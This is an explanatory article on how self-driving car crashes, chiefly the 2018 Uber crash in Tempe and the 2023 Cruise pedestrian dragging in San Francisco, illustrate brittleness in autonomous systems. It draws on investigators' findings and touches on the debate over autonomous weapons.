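# Self-driving car crashes as evidence of how machines handle the unexpected, on roads and in war

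## What is a brittle machine, and how could a car crash be evidence of one?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and watch the road. Several companies now run such cars as taxis in American cities with nobody at the wheel. Most trips pass without incident, but some cars have failed on sights their makers did not foresee, and in 2018 a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. People disagree about whether such failures show how machines would cope with the unexpected in war. Opponents and defenders of autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) both cite the cars, and much of the dispute is about a property that engineers call brittleness.

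### From sensors to steering

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, drew an early link between self-driving cars and weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017). On her account, any autonomous system that moves through a changing environment has to build a world model, an internal picture of what is where, and keep it up to date. A drone can often use a simple model made up of maps, obstacle heights and no-fly zones, with a radar to confirm which altitudes are clear. A car needs a far more detailed model that includes every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and where each of them will be a few seconds from now.

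A self-driving car gets data about its surroundings from sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, so they can pick up signs and brake lights, but they give distance only indirectly. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them, but it gives only a coarse outline. Lidar works similarly with laser pulses, producing a cloud of points that traces shapes precisely but has no colour. Not every company uses all three. Tesla, for example, relies on cameras.

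The software that processes this material has three stages: perception, prediction and planning. Suppose a white delivery van is stopped at the kerb sixty metres ahead, jutting a little into the lane.

Perception comes first. The lidar detects the van as a cluster of points, the camera as a patch of pale pixels, and the radar as an echo from a stationary object. A neural network, a program that engineers tune on many labelled examples instead of writing out its rules, turns these data into a box with a position, a size, a label and a confidence score, such as "vehicle" at 97 per cent. The software then links the box to the one it produced a fraction of a second earlier, building a short history of the object, which in this case shows that the van has not moved.

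The car then uses that history to predict a handful of possible futures, each with a probability. The van will most likely stay where it is, but it may pull out, or its door may swing open. Cummings describes the car as making best guesses from probability distributions at this point, because working through every possible movement of every road user would take too long for safe driving.

The planner compares the paths open to the car, such as waiting behind the van or edging over the centre line to pass. It scores each path for collision risk, legality and comfort, then sends the best one to a controller that sets the steering angle and the brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

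Engineers nearly always use training data to build perception, and now mostly do the same for prediction, whereas older systems projected an object's current speed forward. Planning has relied on handwritten rules. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes this division, in which a learned algorithm labels an object and the label determines which rules the car follows in responding to it. Some companies divide the work less sharply. Tesla and the British company Wayve, for example, train large networks to do most of the work of turning camera images into a driving path. In such designs, perception, prediction and planning are more a description of what the system does than separate programs, so investigators will find it harder to determine which of them failed after a crash.

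In the older design, at least, perception errors carry over into planning, because the planner's only information about the van is the box and the label. If perception produces no box (a missed detection), even excellent rules about parked vans are of no use. Those rules also make the car brake unnecessarily if perception produces a box where there is only a cloud of steam (a false detection).

### Who is driving

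Many crashes that newspapers describe as self-driving involved a car that a human was supposed to be supervising. The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car does all the driving, everywhere). At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but this still counts as driver assistance because the human driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible.

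Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system does all the driving within set limits, but a person must take over when prompted. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines a Level 4 car as one that handles all driving without human intervention, though only in restricted areas or conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, describes its system as Level 4.

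A level describes how a car is being driven, so the same model can crash under different levels. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, federal crash files from autumn 2026 list four Cybercab collisions under automated driving, in Tesla's Austin robotaxi service, and four under Level 2, in a test fleet with steering wheels and human drivers. A Level 2 crash is harder to use as evidence about the machine, because the person who should have been watching could also be at fault.

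A driverless car has no such person, so its designers give it other ways out. One is the minimal risk condition, a safe state, usually a stop, that the car enters when it cannot continue. How safe a stop is depends on where the car makes it. Another is remote assistance, in which a distant human gives the car information or advice when it requests help, but does not drive it. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* reports that Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff make recommendations, which the car's system can accept or reject. It also reports that Tesla's remote operators can take the controls themselves, and had done so before five reported collisions.

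### Where competence ends

Four terms for the limits of a driving system differ in meaning, though writers often use them interchangeably. Simple examples show the differences.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed the system for. People set these limits in advance and write them down. If a company designed its taxi for clear streets, snow that hides the lane markings puts the car outside its domain, even in a city where snow is common.

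An edge case is a rare situation at or beyond the limits of what the designers provided for, and it can arise well inside the domain, in good weather. In an example from Cummings's 2021 article, a lorry driver backed up very slowly towards a driverless shuttle to gain room, expecting it to back up too, as any human driver would have done. Lorries are common, but the designers had not provided for this kind of negotiation. The shuttle had no rule for it and could not reverse in any case, and the two collided.

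An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train a machine-learning system. Cummings notes that software trained almost entirely on images of upright motorcycles may not recognize one lying on its side after an accident. Because companies train on different data, an input can be out of distribution for one company's system but not for another's.

Brittleness is a property of the system, not of the event. David Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, gives the definition used by resilience engineers, who study how complex systems hold up under surprise. Every system has an envelope within which it performs well, surrounded by a transition zone that may be sharp or blurred, well understood or misunderstood. A brittle system shows "rapid performance fall off or collapse" when events push it past that zone. The opposite is graceful extensibility,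 the capacity to stretch.

One example from the road is a traffic sign partly hidden by leaves, a tiny change to the scene. A human driver fills in the rest of the sign from experience, but Cummings reports that a computer vision algorithm could not recognize it. The example illustrates brittleness but doesn't show how current cars perform, because her evidence dates from 2021 or earlier and a present-day car with the sign stored in its map might well cope.

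Cummings defines brittleness slightly differently from Woods. She calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Two cars might both fail to identify the leafy sign. One might drive on at full speed, while the other registers an uncertain object, slows down and requests remote assistance. The vision software in both cars is brittle by Cummings's definition, but only the first car is brittle by Woods's, because the second lost some performance without collapsing. To judge a machine's brittleness on Woods's view, one has to know what the whole system, including its fallbacks and remote helpers, did after the recognition error.

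Woods's framework also distinguishes brittleness from a lack of robustness. In slides the aviation regulator FAA published (2022), "robust" describes only a system that handles disruptions its designers have modelled well, and the capacity to stretch near and beyond the boundary is a separate quality. A car that has passed a thousand tests in snow is robust to snow, but it may still be unable to cope with a mattress in the road. Military writers have adopted the same vocabulary. In *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, the Naval Postgraduate School's Energy Academic Group lists both robustness and extensibility among the qualities it wants in military systems.

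### What a collision can show

Suppose the car hits the parked van. The collision alone proves very little. An investigator might find from the car's logs that it never detected the van, because a tarpaulin gave the van a shape absent from the training data, and that it didn't slow down before impact. That would be brittleness by any definition. But the investigator might instead find that the car labeled the van correctly throughout and that a programmer had set the passing gap too small, which is an ordinary design mistake. Or another driver might have knocked the car sideways.

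Crash totals cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County for the year up to early October, against 219 in all of 2025 and 69 in 2024. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186, and more than 80 per cent caused no apparent injury. The rise came as Waymo put more cars on the road, so it isn't evidence that the cars were becoming more brittle. A stage-by-stage reconstruction of a single crash is better evidence about brittleness, although it can establish only that a kind of failure occurs, not how often.

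### The investigators and their files

Two federal bodies do most of this work in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates selected accidents, determines their probable cause and issues safety recommendations. It cannot fine a company or order a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, sets vehicle safety standards, collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the law treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so the agency's powers over defects cover software as well as physical parts such as brakes.

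NHTSA and the NTSB often look at the same events for different purposes. After Waymo cars in Austin passed school buses that had stopped for children, NHTSA opened a defect inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. Meanwhile, the NTSB was investigating the probable cause. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), NHTSA was examining in November 2026 whether the update had worked, after reports of further illegal passes.

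No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated car must drive. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium, announced in July 2026, that is to gather data for the first such standards. Oversight therefore depends heavily on monitoring cars already on the road, mainly through an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, named companies must report certain crashes if automated driving or Level 2 assistance was active at any time in the thirty seconds before impact. They have five days to report crashes that involve a death, hospital treatment, an air-bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must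 report many minor collisions monthly.

NHTSA's 2025 version of the order is still in force. In May 2026, the agency announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order unchanged for now. It also asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of data collection, mentioned plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and named 106 reporting companies. The 2025 version is narrower than its predecessor. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that it no longer covers Level 2 crashes in which the car needs towing but nobody goes to hospital and no air bag opens.

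NHTSA publishes the reports every month for anyone to download. Companies may ask the agency to keep confidential the three items that would be most useful for studying brittleness: the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Tesla withheld the narratives of all four Cybercab test-fleet crashes, according to AutoGuide. Companies don't have to report the miles they drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. They don't have to report near misses either, so the reports don't show when a car met something bizarre and coped with it. The Austin school-bus incidents also fell outside the order because the cars hit nothing; the school district reported them.

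Even so, armed forces publish little that matches this record, and no comparable public file lists, month by month, when a weapon's software misread its surroundings. The service that operates a weapon often also investigates its failures, and it has good reason to classify sensor data and software, because an enemy could exploit them. Practices vary. The US Air Force, for example, releases some accident board reports but restricts the findings of the separate safety investigations. In combat, investigators may also be unable to reach the wreckage. Robotaxis, by contrast, crash on public streets, in front of witnesses and often other people's cameras. Their logs usually survive, and agencies that neither built nor operate the cars can demand those logs.

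## What went wrong in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) reported that hers was believed to be the first death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a prototype, and Uber meant its system to reach Level 4 on routes it had mapped. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat; her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

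The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, prepared by an NTSB investigator in a group that included Uber and Volvo staff, gives more engineering detail. Uber supplied the logs, and investigators found that the car's speed and movements in them matched the data from Volvo's own recorders. But only Uber's system had recorded how the software labelled Herzberg and predicted her path.

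The car was inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which Uber allowed testing. In Tempe, Uber allowed testing at up to 45 mph, by day or night, on roads other than highways and in most weather. That night the road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times.

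### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 10 feet from the median and the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She was walking from left to right across its path. From then on, the NTSB's timeline shows how the software classified her and how it predicted she would move.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
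|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
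| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | (Vasquez takes the wheel) | |

The first label came from the radar and all the later ones from the lidar. The car slowed slightly towards the end because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software had generated a plan to slow down for that turn.

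Each time the lidar gave Herzberg a new label, except the last, the software at first predicted that she would stay where she was. If one of these labels was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and it persisted, the prediction changed to movement along the left lane, in the direction of traffic. Neither prediction put her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact. The software never predicted that she would walk across the road.

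At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her on the right. That would have worked if she had been stationary, but she was walking to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, the software labelled her a "bicycle" again, and this time it immediately predicted movement in the car's lane. It could no longer steer round her, and it registered an emergency for the first time.

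### Labels, goals and lost history

Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on how the software had labeled the object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally assigned the goal of continuing along that lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. Suppose a sensor finds an object three metres from the kerb, then four, then five. Together, the three positions show that it is crossing the road. But if the label switches from "vehicle" to "other" just before the last reading, software with Uber's rule can use only the five-metre position, and a single position gives neither speed nor direction. Herzberg's label changed so often that the software never built up more than about a second of usable history. Even with that history, the goal attached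 to the label "bicycle" led the software to predict movement along the lane.

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", on the reasoning that nobody knows where an unknown object is heading. It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This does little harm if the object is a bin at the roadside, but if it is a person walking towards the lane, the car does not respond until she is in its path.

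The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use such a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. Since it never gave Herzberg that label, the rule about crosswalks and goals may have mattered less in her case than many accounts suggest. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, for instance, reported that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. In one sentence of its final report, the NTSB also attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere in the report, it writes that the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk. That is more plausible, because a rule for predicting the movements of pedestrians away from crosswalks would be pointless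 if the software could never label them as pedestrians.

The labelling errors occurred in the perception stage, while the three rules were part of the prediction stage. The labelling errors need not have been fatal by themselves, because software that kept Herzberg's successive positions could have projected her path into the car's lane without classifying her correctly.

### The second without braking

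Uber's engineers had also limited how hard the car could brake. They defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 g, or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration builds up, and passengers feel high jerk as a jolt.

In an emergency, the software delayed its own braking for one second, a procedure Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. By the NTSB's timeline, the software warned her only when the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum reported that the warning came when the second began.

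Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms. If a prototype brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there, the driver behind may not be able to stop in time. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents the company recorded between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, although the NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms.

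After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and slowed down gradually, because the designers had ruled out full braking that would only soften an impact. But an emergency, by definition, already required more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car would be about 20 metres closer. The car could therefore brake hard only if the object had moved away or the first estimate had been wrong.

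Two separate restrictions limited emergency braking in the Uber car. Uber's own software could brake quite firmly but suppressed its response in emergencies, and Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Early reports left the impression that Uber had simply turned the brakes off. The NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, quoted in Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, gave Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

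To stop in time, the software would have had to recognise the danger when the car was at least about 28 metres away, assuming the car then braked immediately at 7 m/s². Before the final slowdown the car was travelling at about 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second, and the distance needed to stop from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*). At its original speed, the car would cover those 28 metres in 1.4 seconds.

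Uber's jerk limit prevented the car from braking at 7 m/s² immediately. At 5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up, during which the car travels almost 26 metres and slows only to about 15 metres per second. It then needs another 16 metres to stop, for a total of about 42 metres, so braking would have had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact.

These figures assume perfect brakes, no processing delay and a constant speed until braking begins. The car was already slowing slightly for its turn, so at each moment it was a little closer to Herzberg than in the calculation, which makes both deadlines roughly a tenth of a second earlier. On the other hand, the car only had to slow down enough for her to get across, not stop completely.

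The software missed both deadlines. At 2.1 seconds before impact, its latest prediction was that a bicycle would travel along the next lane, which did not require braking. At 1.4 seconds, it was planning to steer round a stationary object. When it registered the emergency at 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer stop within Uber's limits, even without action suppression.

Braking 1.2 seconds before the impact could still have reduced its force. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg. By the same idealised arithmetic, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 15 and 20 mph. But with the jerk limit in place, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. So removing action suppression would have achieved little unless Uber had also let the brakes come on faster.

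The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response might be technically reasonable in a prototype that was bound to produce false alarms. It objected to combining this with the rule against braking to soften an impact, which left Vasquez as the only safeguard.

### The operator

Vasquez was not watching the road. Her phone had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. Video from a camera facing her shows that while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

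The car's operator told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events to Uber, but its records show that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

The car's video footage makes the road look very dark, but NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found it much easier to see there than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test probably overstates how far away an ordinary driver would notice someone, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

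The NTSB's more careful estimate was that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. When the radar first detected her, the car was still leaving a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. The estimate may allow the driver too little time, because it requires full braking to begin about two seconds before impact, close to the 2.1 seconds that the NTSB calculated the car would need to stop. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. At the 0.92 g that police found the car capable of on that road, a driver could have started braking nearly a second later and still stopped before reaching her.

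The NTSB said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising a machine pay less attention because it usually works well. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Experiments and accident investigations have also found automation complacency in air traffic control, in cockpits and on the bridge of a passenger ship. People are worse at catching failures when failures are rare, so improving the automation can make its supervisor less reliable.

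The human-factors site Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by stressing how badly people supervise automated cars, then naming the supervisor's lapse as the cause. The criticism has some force, because decades of research show that people cannot sustain the constant attention that a test programme like this requires from one person. But it doesn't account for everything Vasquez did. An operator whose mind wanders after 20 uneventful minutes is clearly complacent, but Vasquez had placed the phone in the console before the drive began, and streamed a show throughout the trip against company rules. Her 73 earlier runs may have persuaded her that this was safe, but she still chose to do it.

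The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, listed contributing factors besides Uber's management. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, where Arizona law required her to yield to traffic, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to suggest impairment. Arizona had also done too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

### How Uber ran the tests

When Vasquez began her training, every test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one operator, because a new tablet had made recording easier and the change let it put more cars on the road. But the operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object if the operator used a phone.

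Uber knew that operators used their phones. According to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, Vasquez drove out of the company's garage that night past a poster of a driver staring at a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the others. A camera recorded every operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video unless someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's video.

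Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no background in safety. IEEE Spectrum reported that in place of a safety plan, the company referred staff to a list of norms that included "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter". Arizona required little more of the company, and the committee its governor had set up to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice.

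Turning off Volvo's emergency braking removed another safeguard. Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for this: the two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, avoiding her in 17 versions and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three.

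Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at or slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was meant to work. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 at the correct speed, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. An ordinary driver-assistance feature would probably have done better than the experimental system that replaced it.

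### What changed, and who answered for it

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a speed limit of 25 mph. By then it had rewritten the rules that failed in Tempe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had eliminated action suppression and allowed hard braking even when braking could only soften an impact. It had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which by the earlier calculation shortens the stopping distance from about 42 metres to 32. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency.

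Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. This suggests that the sensors had gathered enough information to prevent her death. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers had already studied. The new version also contained other changes, so it is unclear from the result how much each rule had contributed.

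Uber also said that false alarms had not increased since it eliminated action suppression. But that was at speeds of up to 25 mph, so it doesn't show that the worry about false alarms was misplaced at 45 mph.

After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department under an experienced manager. The NTSB welcomed these measures and recommended that NHTSA require every developer to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. These assessments were voluntary at the time, and NHTSA did not evaluate them.

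Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. As Fortune pointed out, the settlement meant that no civil court would set a precedent on liability for autonomous cars. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who was handling the case, cleared Uber of criminal liability (Fortune, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street-safety advocates disliked the decision to hold only the person behind the wheel accountable. IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash* reports that her lawyers later argued Uber should share the responsibility, because it had not put a second employee in the car and the emergency braking was off. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised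 probation, according to Newsday (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested how responsibility should be divided between an operator and the company that designed her job.

### Is a person pushing a bicycle an edge case?

Uber's designers had clearly not provided for Herzberg, so whether she counts as an edge case depends on whether the situation was rare.

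There is a good case that a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was not unexpected. People do it every day, and Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. The company trained its operators to handle them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software did not account for them. The NTSB concluded that anyone testing in a city should anticipate them. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident and described it as "predictable and avoidable". He noted that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 per cent in darkness. At the crash site, a brick path across the median looked like a walkway, although there were signs against crossing.

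The opposite answer is that even a company that had prepared for jaywalkers might not have prepared for this one. Herzberg was wheeling a bicycle at night, side-on to the car, in a place where the software expected traffic to be moving along the lane. Her outline combined features of a pedestrian and a cyclist, and the bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. People wheel bicycles across multi-lane roads at night far less often than they walk across them. Local records wouldn't have drawn attention to the danger either, since they listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch in ten years.

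The car only needed to register that something was moving across the road towards its lane, not that it was a person with a bicycle. That is a very ordinary hazard, so the crash is a poor example of an edge case, however the blame is divided between machine learning and ordinary engineering. The sight of a person with a bicycle may well have been unusual for the labelling software, perhaps even an out-of-distribution input, but we can't establish that from the timeline of labels without knowing what images Uber had trained the software on.

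The crash is a better example of brittleness in Woods's sense, which concerns how the whole system copes once something has gone wrong. A less brittle car would have slowed down while its software still couldn't identify what was ahead. Uber's car stayed above 43 mph while its software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian. By the time the software detected an emergency, the safety driver, who was the only remaining safeguard, was looking at her phone.

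## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023?

Five and a half years after the Tempe crash, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi with nobody inside, which ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a company in which General Motors (GM) held about 79 per cent.

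Most of the evidence comes from two firms that Cruise hired. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and video, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told the authorities afterwards. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined them into one timeline and disputed some of their conclusions. He had no outside funding but had to rely on the same reports. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

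### Seventeen seconds at Market Street

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking. She went over its bonnet and onto its roof, then fell into the robotaxi's lane.

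The times below are in seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. Koopman read the first two speeds off Exponent's graph.

| Time (s) | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
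| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | 7.7 or less | The software registers a malfunction |
| 8.8 | 0 | The robotaxi stops for good |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The car then dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and attributed the dragging to a series of wrong estimates.

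### Four errors

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's perception worked well. It detected her 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, correctly labelled her as a pedestrian and tracked her along the pavement and into the road. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, as she tumbled over that car, the software began to track her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Cruise's software failed to follow a person moving in this way. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software had discarded Herzberg's tracking history under a rule its engineers wrote.

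Exponent concluded that the missing label played no part in the dragging, because Cruise had designed the software to treat anything other than a vehicle or large object as it would a pedestrian after a collision. This rule was more cautious than Uber's for unidentified objects. Exponent found that the poor record of the pedestrian's position did contribute to the dragging.

The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which it inferred from the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact. By then the woman was face down in front of the car and largely hidden from the lidars that supplied those tracks. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the side impact triggered a milder response,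 an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

Even with that mistake, the car did not need to move. It was already in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane between it and the kerb. But Cruise's stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car set off again.

The fourth error was that the software briefly detected the woman's feet and lower legs but never labelled or tracked them. Self-driving cars have no sensors to detect objects underneath them, as Cummings (2026) points out in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, but this car's left-side wide-angle camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that Cruise had not trained the software on pictures of legs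 sticking out from under a car. If so, the camera image was an out-of-distribution input, but, as with Uber's software, nobody can confirm that without the training data.

The motion of the car's wheels also showed that something was wrong. The left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after the impact and set off the anti-lock brakes. Two seconds into the pull-over, the same wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. The left rear wheel then turned so differently from the others that the software registered a malfunction in the car, rather than a trapped person, and stopped. Otherwise the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet.

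Koopman points out that Cruise's own definitions describe this last stop as gradual, although Exponent calls it "immediate". The timings support Koopman, because the car took another three seconds to stop. Even from 7.7 mph, its average deceleration was only about 0.12 g, compared with 0.44 g in the first stop.

### A safety manoeuvre for a different accident

Cruise had designed the pull-over to minimize risk by stopping the car away from moving traffic. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco's emergency crews had complained dozens of times that year about robotaxis in their way. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led Cruise to make its cars clear the lane so quickly, although he found no such explanation in Exponent's redacted report.

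A careful human driver would also pull over after a scrape with another vehicle. But pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly identified the type of collision. That is difficult just after it hits a person, who may be underneath the car or too close for its sensors to detect. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

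Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff before moving. Waiting unnecessarily holds up traffic a little longer, which is far less serious than moving when it isn't safe and possibly crushing someone. Once Cruise's software had recorded a side impact, it gave no weight to the risk of crushing someone.

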